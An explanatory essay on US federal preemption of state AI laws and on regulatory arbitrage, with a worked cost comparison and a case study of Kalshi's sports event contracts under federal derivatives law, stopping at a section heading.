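# Regulatory arbitrage between federal and state authority over AI systems

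## Federal and state power over AI, and what preemption does

In the United States, the federal government and the states can both regulate the same business. When their laws conflict, federal law displaces state law, which is called preemption. Because the two levels of government often impose different burdens, a firm can gain a lot from regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging its product, corporate form or location so that lighter rules apply while its underlying activity stays much the same.

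Much of the division of power over AI is unsettled. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes federal governance as executive and voluntary, with binding rules coming from the states and from sector-specific laws. Several states have passed AI safety laws. Members of Congress have drafted bills to displace them, including one covered in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a December 2025 executive order seeks to do so through lawsuits and funding conditions. The privacy group EPIC has contested all of these federal efforts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A developer planning next year's safety work therefore has to guess whether federal or state rules will bind it.

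### Who may legislate

States can regulate AI under their police power, a general power to govern for public health, safety and welfare. Congress has no such general power and must rely on a specific power in the Constitution, usually the power to regulate commerce "among the several States". That power easily covers selling access to a model to customers across the country. Justice Clarence Thomas argued for a narrower reading than current doctrine in a concurrence to the Supreme Court's *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), which no other justice joined. He wrote that the clause covers buying, selling and bartering across state lines but not manufacturing. If his view prevailed, a federal rule on selling models would have a stronger constitutional basis than one on training them.

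The federal and state governments can both legislate on AI, and the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution determines which law prevails when they conflict. The clause makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to them, even when state law is contrary.

That clause does not list federal policies or preferences. The Supreme Court recently reaffirmed this limit in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). A soldier injured by a suicide bomber at a US base in Afghanistan sued the bomber's employer, a military contractor, under South Carolina negligence law. An appeals court threw the suit out, reasoning that such wartime claims are a federal matter. The justices reversed by six to three, repeating that there is no preemption "without a constitutional text or a federal statute to assert it". They left in place a narrow doctrine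 for "uniquely federal interests", which still requires a significant conflict with state law. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) applies the same principle to AI, stating that displacing state AI laws generally takes an act of Congress, even if there is an executive order.

Federal agencies can also displace state law when they act under authority from Congress. Thomas doubts even this, because the Supremacy Clause does not mention agency rules.

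### Express and implied preemption

In express preemption, Congress explicitly overrides state law in the text of a statute. For example, if a federal AI act barred states from imposing testing requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones, it would override a state law that required an extra month of testing before release.

How far a federal statute displaces state law depends heavily on its wording. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer, shows that the Supreme Court has given stock phrases fairly stable meanings. A clause displacing state laws "related to" a subject is broad. In the airline deregulation statute, it displaced state guidelines on fare advertising. "Covering" is narrower. Under a railway safety statute that used the word, federal speed limits displaced claims that a train went too fast, but federal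 rules on crossings did not displace a claim about inadequate warning devices. The word "requirements" normally includes tort duties, the court-made duties that let injured people sue for damages, but "law or regulation" in a boating statute did not.

*Durnell* shows how far such a clause can reach. John Durnell used the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years, developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma and won $1.25 million from a Missouri jury because the label carried no cancer warning. The federal pesticide statute bars state labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" federal ones. The Environmental Protection Agency had approved the label without a warning, and the manufacturer could not lawfully add one on its own. Seven justices held that the approved label was itself the federal requirement, so the jury's verdict could not stand. Justices Jackson and Gorsuch dissented because they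 thought Missouri required only what the federal statute already did, an adequate warning. Hjelmaas (2026), in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, expects similar results wherever Congress pairs an approval regime with a clause like this. If Congress did so for AI, a federal agency's approval of a developer's safety plan could block state lawsuits over what the plan left out.

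Implied preemption has no such clause behind it. Courts infer it from the federal scheme, in one of three ways.

*Field preemption* applies when federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that it leaves no room for state law. Suppose Congress created a licensing agency for advanced AI models and gave it exclusive authority over their training, testing and release. A state licensing law would then be preempted even if it copied the federal standard. Courts are reluctant to find that Congress has occupied a field, and a long and detailed federal statute is not enough to prove it. Federal law does occupy the field of nuclear safety, yet the Supreme Court allowed a punitive damages award under state law against a laboratory whose employee was contaminated with plutonium.

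*Impossibility preemption* applies when a firm cannot obey both federal and state law. For example, a federal rule might order developers to destroy any test output containing instructions for making a pathogen within 30 days, while a state orders them to keep it for a year. The doctrine extends beyond literal impossibility. Generic drug makers must copy the brand-name label, and they escaped state failure-to-warn claims even though they could have asked the federal regulator for a stronger label or stopped selling the drug.

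*Obstacle preemption* covers state laws that a firm could obey but that would frustrate what Congress was trying to do. For example, if Congress let AI developers choose among several methods of outside audit so that it could compare them in use, a state law requiring one method would defeat the comparison. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a plaintiff argued that her car should have had a driver's airbag. The Court found her claim preempted because federal regulators had deliberately given carmakers a choice of restraints, partly to let the technology develop, and the claim would have removed that choice. Eleven years later, in *Williamson v. Mazda*, the Court allowed a similar claim about seatbelts because the choice in that regulation rested on minor concerns about design and cost. Whether a federal option preempts state law can therefore depend on the reason for the option. Justices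 Thomas and Gorsuch want the Court to abandon obstacle preemption, though Adkins and colleagues considered theirs a minority view as of 2023.

*Geier* also shows drafters of an AI statute that an express preemption clause may not set the limits of preemption. The automobile act's express clause did not cover the plaintiff's claim, but the claim still failed on implied preemption grounds.

### The presumption against preemption

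State lawyers defending an AI safety law start with an advantage, at least on paper. Since 1947 the Supreme Court has instructed judges to assume that Congress did not mean to override the states' historic police powers unless that was its "clear and manifest purpose", and protecting public safety is one of the oldest of those powers.

Courts apply the presumption against preemption inconsistently. Adkins and colleagues list several decisions that found preemption without mentioning it. In 2000 the Supreme Court refused to apply it in a case about oil tankers, citing a long federal presence in maritime commerce, but in 2009 the Court applied it to drug labels despite a century of federal regulation. A 2016 decision suggested that the presumption does not apply when a statute has an express preemption clause. Four federal appeals courts then stopped applying it in such cases, while the Third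 Circuit kept it for subjects that states have traditionally regulated.

The majority in *Durnell* never mentions the presumption against preemption, though the Court had relied on it in 2005 when reading the same pesticide clause. Reed Smith's *Supreme Court Roundup Decision* (2026), written by lawyers who defend manufacturers, treats the silence as further proof that the presumption no longer applies when a statute expressly preempts state law. The silence is not a holding, but a state would still be unwise to count on the presumption to overcome a plainly worded clause. A state has a better chance with the presumption where Congress has said nothing about preemption and a company asks a court to infer it.

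### Floors, ceilings, savings clauses and moratoria

Congress can also choose how much state law to displace. Suppose a federal statute requires AI developers to report serious incidents to a federal agency within 72 hours, and a state statute requires them to report to state officials within 24 hours. (*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* notes similar real deadlines, 72 hours in New York's AI statute and 24 hours for the most urgent incidents in California's.) At 9 a.m. on Monday, a developer covered by both laws discovers that someone has stolen its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.

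| What Congress enacts | Report to the state by Tuesday, 9 a.m.? | Report to the federal agency by Thursday, 9 a.m.? |
|---|---|---|
| 72-hour floor | Yes | Yes |
| 72-hour ceiling | No | Yes |
| Ceiling, with a savings clause for stricter state reporting laws | Yes | Yes |
| Ceiling, with a savings clause for tort claims | No, though people harmed by the delay may sue | Yes |
| 72-hour duty and a three-year moratorium on state AI laws | Not until the moratorium ends | Yes |
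| Three-year moratorium alone | Not until the moratorium ends | No |

A floor is a federal minimum that states may exceed, and a ceiling is a federal standard that they may not. Under the ceiling, the state law is preempted even though the developer could meet both deadlines by reporting on Tuesday. When California imposed extra rules on slaughterhouses, the Supreme Court struck them down under a federal clause barring state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones, even though the slaughterhouses could follow both sets. Under the same line of cases, states may impose duties that match the federal one and attach their own damages remedies to them. A state might therefore keep a 72-hour rule of its own, although a duty to notify a second set of officials could count as an addition.

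A savings clause lists the state laws that a federal statute leaves in force. Duke University (2022) stresses in a one-page guide to preemption that the clause's effect depends greatly on its wording. The table shows this: one version lets states require more than the federal minimum for incident reports, while the other leaves only the threat of a lawsuit. That threat may be weaker than it looks, because in *Geier* the statute's savings clause for common-law liability did not stop the Court from finding the claim an obstacle to federal policy.

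If Congress imposed the 72-hour duty without addressing state law, the developer's preemption argument would depend on why Congress chose 72 hours. Impossibility would not help the developer, because a report filed by the earlier state deadline would satisfy both laws. It would have a decent obstacle argument if Congress chose the longer period so that firms could investigate before raising an alarm, but a poor one if 72 hours was just a convenient outer limit.

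A moratorium bans states from making or enforcing laws on a subject for a fixed period. It need not impose any federal duty, so the last row of the table lists no obligations. National Constitution Center's *Interpretation & Debate* confirms that Congress has at least some authority to put a topic wholly off limits to the states. A moratorium must be drafted carefully, because Congress may regulate people and firms but may not give orders to state legislatures. The airline statute is worded like an order ("no State shall enact or enforce"), but the Court treats it as valid because it reads the statute as giving airlines a right to operate under federal constraints alone. Courts would need to read a moratorium on AI laws as giving developers a similar right.

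The Senate voted 99 to 1 in 2025 against a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) takes the vote as a signal that Congress is not prepared to end state authority over AI. The vote is weaker evidence of how Congress would treat a shorter moratorium, such as the three-year one in the June 2026 draft.

### What counts as regulatory arbitrage

The standard definition of regulatory arbitrage comes from the law professor Victor Fleischer, who says it occurs when parties exploit "a gap between the economics of a deal and its regulatory treatment" (abstract reprinted in TaxProf Blog's *Fleischer* (2010)). *The Law of Two Prices* (Partnoy, 2019) similarly places it in the gap between a transaction's economic substance and its legal treatment. Under both definitions, the legal treatment changes while the substance stays the same.

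Suppose the 24-hour state duty applies only to companies that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. A developer that splits one training project between two subsidiaries to keep each below the threshold is attempting arbitrage. If it trains above the threshold and reports a false figure, that is evasion. Hiring staff who can file a report overnight is ordinary compliance, and so is training a smaller model, because the developer has changed the activity itself. Asking the legislature to raise the threshold is lobbying, because it seeks to change the rule for every firm rather than one firm's position under it.

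The line between arbitrage and evasion is hard to police because a firm can claim a favourable legal label today, while a court may take years to decide whether it fits. Partnoy argues, in the abstract published with *Volume 107* of the *Georgetown Law Journal*, that scholars should stop calling arbitrage "perfectly legal" and should ask, among other things, whether the decision-makers reasonably believed they deserved the lighter treatment. That seems right for novel products, where nobody can yet be sure what the law is.

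Firms can use three main choices for regulatory arbitrage. The first is the legal category of a product or relationship. *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* gives the example of Uber, which organised its affairs so that its drivers would not count as employees. Where the law allows, firms can also choose the agency that licenses or supervises them. The third choice is place. The same essay cites Facebook, which changed its user terms so that less of the data it held would fall under Europe's strict privacy laws. Preemption makes all three choices more valuable, because a choice that brings a firm under a federal ceiling can free it from the additional duties of all fifty states at once.

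## How a firm compares legal categories and jurisdictions

A firm that can choose its legal category, its regulator or its location has to work out what each choice would cost. Its lawyers list the realistic options, such as selling the same product under a different label or moving the head office to another state. For each option they estimate the cost of compliance, the chance and size of a penalty, and lost sales. They subtract the cost of restructuring from any saving, and the firm takes the cheapest option.

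In symbols, a firm gains by leaving its current position (0) for a new one (1) if:

(C₀ + p₀F₀ + L₀) − (C₁ + p₁F₁ + L₁) > R₁

- C is the cost of complying with the rules that come with the position.
- p is the chance that the firm ends up paying a penalty.
- F is the size of that penalty, including legal fees and refunds.
- L is the profit the firm loses on sales it can no longer make.
- R is the cost of restructuring, including the extra trouble of running a more awkward structure afterwards.

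Victor Fleischer states the same condition in words in *Regulatory Arbitrage* (Texas Law Review, 2010). A company might run best under Delaware's corporate law but incorporate in Bermuda to save tax. This is rational as long as the tax saving exceeds what the company loses under the less suitable corporate law.

### A worked example

Suppose a state requires anyone who sells a "health advice service" to its residents to hold a licence and have clinicians review the advice. A company based in that state sells a chatbot that answers questions about sleep and diet. It could obey the law, relabel the chatbot as "general wellness information", move its head office to a neighbouring state, or stop selling to the state's residents. The figures below are invented and show millions of dollars over three years.

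| Option | Compliance (C) | Expected penalty (p × F) | Lost sales (L) | Restructuring (R) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay and obey | 6.0 | 2% × 10 = 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 6.2 |
| Relabel | 1.0 | 20% × 12 = 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 4.7 |
| Move the head office | 6.0 | 2% × 10 = 0.2 | 0 | 3.0 | 9.2 |
| Leave the market | 0 | 0 | 8.0 | 0.2 | 8.2 |

Relabelling saves $2.0 million before restructuring costs of $0.5 million, leaving the company $1.5 million better off, even though a few clinics stop buying a product that disclaims health advice. Moving saves nothing, because the law applies to sales to residents and the company still sells to them.

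The 20% chance of a penalty is the weakest number in the table. If the chance were above 32.5%, relabelling would cost more than obeying the law. The state could get the same result by raising the penalty from $12 million to $20 million, but a small company may ignore the increase because it can't pay more than it owns.

A firm making this comparison counts harm to users only if it leads to a penalty or a lost sale. Murray (2026) objects to this approach to compliance in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, which traces the term "regulatory arbitrage" to discussions of offshore finance in the era of deregulation. Murray argues that such calculations have since become central to compliance work and have weakened society's ability to manage shared risks.

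### What makes arbitrage possible

Regulatory arbitrage requires a gap in the law and a product that needs little change to take advantage of it. Some gaps exist because two bodies of law classify the same business differently. When the private equity firm Blackstone sold shares to the public in 2007, it presented itself as a passive investor for tax purposes and as an active manager under the securities laws, which let it avoid the heavier burden under each. Other gaps exist within a single body of law. Foreign investors owed a 30% tax on dividends from US shares, so some signed contracts with banks that paid them the same amounts in a form not classified as dividends.

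Firms can also exploit differences between the law before and after a change. Fleischer cites research on people who died within two weeks of a change in US estate tax. A potential saving of $10,000 raised the probability of dying in the lower-tax period by 1.6%, though some heirs may have misreported the date. An AI developer has far more control over a release date, and could launch early, before a new testing rule takes effect.

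Vague definitions widen all these gaps. If lawyers can reasonably disagree about what "health advice" means, the company in the example can act on the reading it prefers and hope that a court agrees. New technology makes this easier, because a firm can argue that legislators never had its product in mind.

Under self-certification, a firm declares that its product complies and may then offer it. The firm therefore makes the first legal classification, as the exchange Kalshi did with contracts that pay out based on sports results. A regulator that disagrees has to act against a product that already has customers.

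A regulator may also have little reason to disagree with the firm. An agency funded by fees from the firms it supervises, such as the federal agency that charters national banks, loses income when those firms leave. This gives a firm with a choice of regulators some bargaining power, though it doesn't prove that any particular decision was lenient.

Slow courts lower the cost of being wrong about the law. For a company that discounts future money at 10% a year, a $12 million penalty due in five years costs about $7.5 million today. Meanwhile, the company keeps its customers and can use the revenue to defend itself in court. It may also become so popular that officials no longer want to win the case.

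### Changing the law instead of the label

Some companies plan from the beginning to rely on their popularity with users. In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, Pollman and Barry (2017) use the title phrase to mean entering a business whose success depends largely on changing the law, as they argue Uber, Airbnb and Tesla did. Such companies often start in a legal grey area, try to grow "too big to ban" before regulators respond, and then mobilise their users.

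In 2015, for example, New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, wanted to cap the growth of services like Uber. Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app, which showed users a 25-minute wait for a car and then sent them to a petition. The company also offered free rides to a protest at City Hall, and officials received more than 20,000 emails in five days. The city dropped the plan but imposed a cap three years later.

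Tesla wanted to sell cars directly to customers, which many states prohibited to protect car dealers. Those laws had survived for over fifty years despite repeated attempts by the big carmakers to weaken them, but within a few years Tesla won exceptions or court cases in several states. Money alone doesn't guarantee this kind of success. The group ResponsibleOhio spent over $20 million on a ballot initiative to legalise marijuana and give its backers the exclusive right to grow it for recreational use, but voters rejected it.

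Barry and Pollman's 2016 draft of the article distinguishes regulatory entrepreneurship from arbitrage as Fleischer defines it. A regulatory entrepreneur enters a business whose legality is uncertain and tries to change the law to fit the business, rather than reshaping the business to fit the law. In the table, arbitrage means choosing the cheapest row, while regulatory entrepreneurship means trying to change the numbers. The firm may not need the law amended, since a credible promise not to enforce it brings the expected penalty close to zero.

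A company can use existing legal categories to its advantage while also trying to change the law. Uber classified its drivers as non-employees under existing employment law while it campaigned to change taxi law. However, the two strategies seem to suit different firms. Fleischer finds that large, well-governed companies plan more aggressively than start-ups because they can afford elite lawyers and manage complicated structures. Barry and Pollman find many regulatory entrepreneurs among start-ups. A plausible reason is that start-ups have little to lose if the law goes against them and much to gain if they win.

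Whether the public gains is disputed. Laws like the dealer rules give a small group a large benefit and spread the cost over everyone else, so few people bother to oppose them. A company that organises its customers can overcome that apathy, and *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) identifies overlooked opportunities for democratic feedback in this. But the company will choose to attack the laws that cost it money. Barry and Pollman expect that, overall, government will become more responsive to business.

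### What defeats arbitrage

The simplest defence against relocation is to attach the duty to something the firm can't easily move, usually its customers. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court refused to strike down a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although farmers in other states raise almost all the pork that Californians eat. A farmer whose pork is sold in California therefore can't avoid the law by raising the pigs in Iowa.

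Moving helps a firm avoid a rule much more when the other party can move too. After the United States tightened its rules on derivatives ahead of other countries, US banks shifted up to 60% of their activity in privately negotiated derivatives abroad, much of it to less regulated places, according to Gandré, Mariathasan and colleagues (2021). Two international banks can easily book a trade in another country, but a bank that wants a customer in Ohio has to deal with someone in Ohio. Similarly, an AI developer could escape a state law on training models by training them elsewhere, but a law on offering models to the state's residents would still apply.

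Relabelling and splitting require other defences. A US investment fund can avoid some regulation by having fewer than 100 investors. If that were the only rule, a manager could serve thousands of people by stacking partnerships with 99 members each. Congress prevented this by requiring funds, in suspicious cases, to count the people behind a partnership. AI laws could similarly count a developer's subsidiaries together, so that it could not split up to stay below computing-power or revenue thresholds.

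Precise rules can invite more planning. In 2004 Congress decided to treat a company that reincorporated abroad as American if at least 80% of its ownership stayed the same. Bankers responded by pitching deals that would transfer 21% to a new owner. Broad rules against transactions with an improper motive avoid this problem but have often proved ineffective in tax law.

Fleischer is more hopeful about rules that force a firm to change what it does. In the 1970s and early 1980s, doctors and lawyers bought into businesses such as alpaca farms for the tax losses, without working in them. Congress then limited investors' use of losses from businesses in which they took no active part. Ten hours a month on an alpaca farm is a lot of time for a busy doctor, so the shelter lost much of its appeal. For AI, a law that covered any system people use for medical advice would be harder to avoid than one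 that covered only systems sold as medical products.

Factors outside the law also limit regulatory arbitrage. Shareholders find complicated structures hard to understand, and customers may not want the relabelled product. *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* adds that technology companies need public acceptance and that a location offers resources as well as laws. A developer that leaves a state for lighter rules elsewhere may also leave behind its engineers and investors.

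### The California effect

A large market can make its strict rules the standard elsewhere. Suppose lighter rules outside California would save a manufacturer $3 million, but making a separate version for those states would cost $5 million. The manufacturer will sell the California version everywhere. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995), after the state's strict limits on car exhaust.

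The effect depends on the firm being unwilling to give up the large market and unable to serve it cheaply with a separate product. Often, though, a firm can make a separate product cheaply. For years carmakers built separate versions for California, and the state's exhaust standards spread partly because other states chose to adopt them. For AI products, the ease of separating markets depends on the requirement. A developer can easily show a warning only to people in California, but a safety test done on a model before release covers users in every state.

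### Competition between regulators

When firms can choose between regulators, the regulators may compete for them. The pessimistic view is that each regulator relaxes its rules to attract or keep firms, in a race to the bottom. Tung and Henderson (2012), in *Reverse Regulatory Arbitrage*, apply that description to US banks before the financial crisis and propose letting bank examiners choose their banks instead.

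*Regulatory Arbitrage and the Persistence of Financial Misconduct*, by Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson, provides more direct evidence of who takes advantage of a choice between regulators. Many US financial advisers can work under federal supervision or under state insurance regulators, who are often laxer. The study identified thousands of advisers who left the federal system after committing serious misconduct. This shows that bad actors move to the weaker regime, but not that states weakened their rules to attract them.

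The advantage of leaving a strict regulator can last even as more firms switch, so the pressure on that regulator can last too. In financial markets, traders who exploit a price difference tend to eliminate it, but Partnoy argues that under regulatory arbitrage, two equivalent transactions can go on having different prices for as long as the rules differ.

The optimistic view is that regulators make fewer bad rules when firms can leave. If a state imposes a costly rule that protects nobody, firms can go elsewhere, which gives the state a reason to repeal it. Some scholars attribute Delaware's success in attracting companies to this kind of competition, which they describe as a race to the top in corporate law. States can also learn from each other's policies. Justice Louis Brandeis made the classic argument for this in 1932, when he wrote that one state could try a new policy without risk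 to the rest of the country.

Fleischer thinks arbitrage weakens part of this argument. A company may choose a place for its tax rate and accept worse corporate law to get it, so its choice is weak evidence of which corporate law is better. The public is then worse off, because the company runs less efficiently and other taxpayers bear more of the tax burden. One remedy is to let a company choose its corporate law but tax it where it actually operates.

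Nabilou considers uniform rules, the usual proposal for ending a race to the bottom, misguided at best for hedge funds and thinks they could increase risk to the financial system. He would rather regulate the funds through the lenders and investors who deal with them and have more reputation to lose. Tarko and Farrant (2019) find both standard views of regulation unrealistic, because the pessimistic view usually assumes a monopoly regulator and the optimistic view assumes that competition among regulators will produce efficient rules.

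Whether competition between jurisdictions protects people depends on who suffers when the rules are too weak. Investors can pay less for shares in a company that chooses bad corporate law, so the company has a reason to choose well. A dishonest adviser's clients have no say in who supervises him and may not know that he switched regulators. Serious AI accidents would resemble the second case, since many victims might never have used the model or dealt with its developer. Competition between states is therefore a weak safeguard against such accidents. The case for letting states experiment is stronger, provided that their laws cover sales to their own residents and developers can't escape them by moving.

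## Sports event contracts: a federal label against state gambling law

Kalshi, a New York company, runs an exchange where customers trade event contracts, whose payout depends on whether a stated event happens. Since January 2025 those events have included football games. Kalshi classifies the contracts as swaps, a type of derivative that Congress placed under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal derivatives regulator. Dozens of states consider the contracts sports bets and want Kalshi to get a gambling licence or stop offering them.

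Like the states, Kalshi has described its sports contracts as betting. *KalshiEX, LLC v. Assad* (Nelson and Lee, 2026), a ruling of the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court, quotes Kalshi advertising itself as "the first app for legal sports betting in all 50 states". Sports made up over 90% of Kalshi's trades in 2025 and 95% of its revenue.

### One contract from listing to payout

Kalshi let customers trade on the January 3, 2026 game between the Carolina Panthers and the Tampa Bay Buccaneers. They could trade on who would win, whether Tampa Bay would win by more than 2.5 points, whether the teams would score at least 45 points combined, and whether a particular player would score a touchdown. Judge Roth listed these contracts in her dissent in *KalshiEX, LLC v. Flaherty* (Porter, 2026), the Third Circuit ruling on New Jersey's gambling laws. The simplest pays $1 if Tampa Bay wins.

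To list contracts, Kalshi needed a federal licence as a "designated contract market", an exchange on which the public may trade futures and swaps. The CFTC granted it in 2020 after a nine-month review. A licensed exchange doesn't need approval for each new contract. It can self-certify the contract in a written filing and open trading the next business day. Kalshi self-certified sports contracts in January 2025, a month after a competitor began offering similar ones. The CFTC can review a contract and prohibit it, but it hadn't done so for any sports contract by the time of the Third Circuit's ruling in April 2026.

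The prices here are invented. One customer buys 100 "yes" contracts at 60 cents each, and another buys 100 "no" contracts at 40 cents, so together they put up $100. If Tampa Bay scores early, the price of "yes" might rise to 75 cents, and the first customer could sell for a $15 profit before the game ends. After the game, whoever holds the winning contracts collects the $100. Kalshi keeps a fee, say $2 in total, whoever wins.

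A sportsbook normally takes the other side of its customers' bets, while Kalshi mostly matches customers with each other. The law professor Steve Vladeck notes in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess* (2026) that Kalshi sometimes takes part in the trades as well. The two businesses make money differently, but that matters much less to someone who wants to put $60 on Tampa Bay. Roth found Kalshi's offerings "virtually indistinguishable" from those of the online sportsbooks DraftKings and FanDuel.

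### The statute behind the label

The Commodity Exchange Act began as a law on grain futures. Congress created the CFTC in 1974 and, after the financial crisis, added swaps to its jurisdiction through the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. In an ordinary swap, an airline might pay a bank a fixed price for fuel and receive the market price in return, which protects the airline if fuel prices rise.

The statutory definition is far wider than that example and includes any contract under which a payment depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". Another provision bars everyone except "eligible contract participants", mostly institutions and wealthy investors, from entering into a swap outside a designated contract market. An ordinary customer can therefore trade swaps only on an exchange like Kalshi's.

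The Act gives the CFTC "exclusive jurisdiction" over swaps traded on such an exchange. A savings clause in the same subsection preserves the authority of state regulators "except as hereinabove provided", that is, except where the CFTC's jurisdiction is exclusive. Elsewhere the Act preserves state law for transactions off federally registered exchanges.

Dodd-Frank also added a "special rule" that allows, but does not require, the CFTC to prohibit an event contract as contrary to the public interest if it involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, activity that is illegal under federal or state law, or something similar. In 2011, however, the CFTC adopted Rule 40.11, which forbids exchanges from listing contracts that involve gaming. An exchange could still certify such a contract and open trading, and the contract would stay listed unless the CFTC intervened.

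### Kalshi's earlier position on sports

In 2023 the CFTC used the special rule to prohibit Kalshi's contracts on which party would control Congress. Kalshi sued and won in September 2024. Its case depended on showing that election contracts didn't involve "gaming". It argued that the word meant contracts on games, gave sports as the classic example, and told the appeals court that Congress had not wanted sports betting on derivatives exchanges. Kalshi was listing sports contracts within months of winning.

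In a letter to the CFTC's acting chair, Caroline Pham, Kalshi's opponents cited its "on-the-record statements" as a reason to treat sports contracts as prohibited. The letter is reprinted in *2026 Membership Book FINAL*.

The earlier argument hurts Kalshi less than it seems to, because courts have to decide what the statute means regardless of what a company once said about it. And if sports contracts are the "gaming" contracts Congress had in mind, Congress seems to have expected the CFTC to deal with them, which is close to Kalshi's current position. Kalshi will find it much harder to explain away the claim about what Congress wanted.

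### What the federal label saves

Kalshi operates under a federal licence instead of a gambling licence in each state. If its argument succeeds, the company also avoids state limits on who may bet and on what. Many states bar anyone under 21 from sports betting, and New Jersey restricts bets on college games. States that allow sports betting also have detailed schemes to protect customers from gambling addiction.

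New Jersey raised its tax on online sports betting to 19.75% of revenue (bets taken minus winnings paid) in July 2025. A licensed sportsbook owes the state $19.75 on $100 of revenue, while an exchange with $100 in fee revenue owes none of that tax if federal law displaces the state's gambling regime. In Nevada, where the rate is 6.75%, the exchange would save $6.75. On the $2 fee from the Tampa Bay trade, it would save about 40 cents in New Jersey and 14 cents in Nevada.

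Access to closed markets may be worth more to Kalshi than avoiding the tax. Roth counted nearly 40 states with some form of legal sports betting as of July 2025. In the others, including Utah, a sportsbook can't get a licence and so has no legal sales, while Kalshi can advertise in all fifty states.

The label does require Kalshi to run its exchange under CFTC oversight, and the agency is adding reporting requirements. From 29 January 2027, exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities and report event contracts under the regime for futures, according to *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026). Such rules help a regulator catch manipulation but do little for a 19-year-old who is losing money.

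State penalties have looked small beside these savings. New Jersey threatened Kalshi with charges that carry fines of up to $100,000, and investors recently valued the company at $40 billion. Still, one of Kalshi's business partners refused to list its contracts in New Jersey after seeing a letter with a similar threat.

### The two questions in court

Kalshi wins only if its contracts are swaps and federal law displaces state gambling law for swaps traded on a federally regulated exchange. Four federal appeals courts had ruled by early December 2026, and they disagree on both points.

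| Court | Are the contracts swaps? | If they are, does federal law displace state gambling law? | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third Circuit, April 2026 | Yes | Yes | Kalshi, against New Jersey |
| Ninth Circuit, August 2026 | No | Yes | Nevada |
| Sixth Circuit, September 2026 | Kalshi had not shown it | No | Ohio and Tennessee |
| Fourth Circuit, November 2026 | No shared answer from the majority | No shared answer from the majority | Maryland |

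All four rulings concern preliminary injunctions, which are temporary orders while a case continues, so the courts assessed Kalshi's chances of success and did not reach final judgments. They did not all apply the same standard. In the Third Circuit, Kalshi needed only a "reasonable chance" of success, which Porter defines as significantly better than negligible but not necessarily better than even. Kalshi's one appellate victory is therefore a little weaker than it appears.

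### Are sports contracts swaps?

Porter reasoned that a football game can have financial consequences for sponsors, advertisers, television networks, the teams and their cities. The definition requires only that the event be "associated with" a potential consequence of that kind. New Jersey argued that the event must be tied to a financial instrument or measure, but Porter replied that the statute contains no such requirement. Even Roth, who dissented, thought sports contracts fit "comfortably" within the statute's plain words.

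Roth also saw the consequences of reading the definition of a swap literally. A bet between neighbours on a ping-pong match has a potential financial consequence, because one of them will win money. If that makes it a swap, the neighbours have broken federal law by not using a licensed exchange, and so has every casino and licensed sportsbook in the country. Roth left the question open because she would have ruled for New Jersey on preemption anyway.

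The Ninth Circuit relied on this problem to reject Kalshi's reading. Katten's *Sports Bets or Swaps?*, a law firm's commentary, sets out the reasoning. In ordinary speech, the Super Bowl is an event, while the winner and the number of touchdowns are its outcomes. Swaps usually transfer an existing risk, such as an airline's exposure to fuel prices, but sports contracts "create risk, largely for ordinary consumers, where none previously existed". The court also doubted that Congress had quietly given a derivatives regulator nationwide control of sports gambling in a law about the financial crisis.

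The distinction between events and outcomes is the weakest of these arguments. A company that insures a concert against rain also cares about an outcome, and it would be odd if a contract on whether the concert takes place were a swap but one on how many people attend were not. The argument from consequences is much stronger. If a reading of the definition would immediately make thousands of licensed businesses illegal, and no one in Congress mentioned that effect, the reading is probably wrong.

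Porter answered that Congress let the CFTC and the securities regulator "further define" swaps, so the agencies can exclude the absurd cases. The CFTC did something like that in October 2026. One rule, which took effect on 19 October, excludes the bets of licensed sportsbooks and casinos from the definition (Tupikova 2026, *CFTC Swap Carve-Out for Licensed Sportsbooks Takes Effect*). The agency also proposed a rule that would write event contracts into the definition (Tupikova 2026, *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition*).

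This removes the threat to sportsbooks but weakens the reasoning. A $60 bet on Tampa Bay is now outside the definition if DraftKings sells it under a state licence, but under the proposal it would be a swap if Kalshi sells it. The game has the same economic consequences in both cases, so the legal category would depend on the seller's licence, which is itself in dispute.

Kalshi's better argument comes from the special rule, in which Congress listed "gaming" among the subjects on which the CFTC may prohibit event contracts. That power would have little point if gaming contracts could never be on a federal exchange. Judge Lee wrote in his separate opinion in the Nevada case that this provision "gives me pause" and that some unusual sports events might be part of a swap. He still voted for Nevada because Rule 40.11 barred gaming contracts regardless of what the statute might allow.

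Katten, whose lawyers represented another exchange that supported Kalshi in the Third Circuit, raises a related difficulty. Kalshi certified the contracts as swaps, and they trade as swaps on a derivatives exchange. If they aren't swaps, it is unclear how they can lawfully trade there. The difficulty is real, but it doesn't obviously help Kalshi. A court could conclude that the contracts shouldn't be on the exchange, and the Ninth Circuit called Kalshi's certification and listing unlawful.

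In a companion case brought by Robinhood, a brokerage that offers sports contracts, the Ninth Circuit (2026) held that these contracts also aren't transactions in "excluded commodities," another category in the Act. That label therefore doesn't shield them from state gambling law in the western states.

### Does federal law displace state gambling law?

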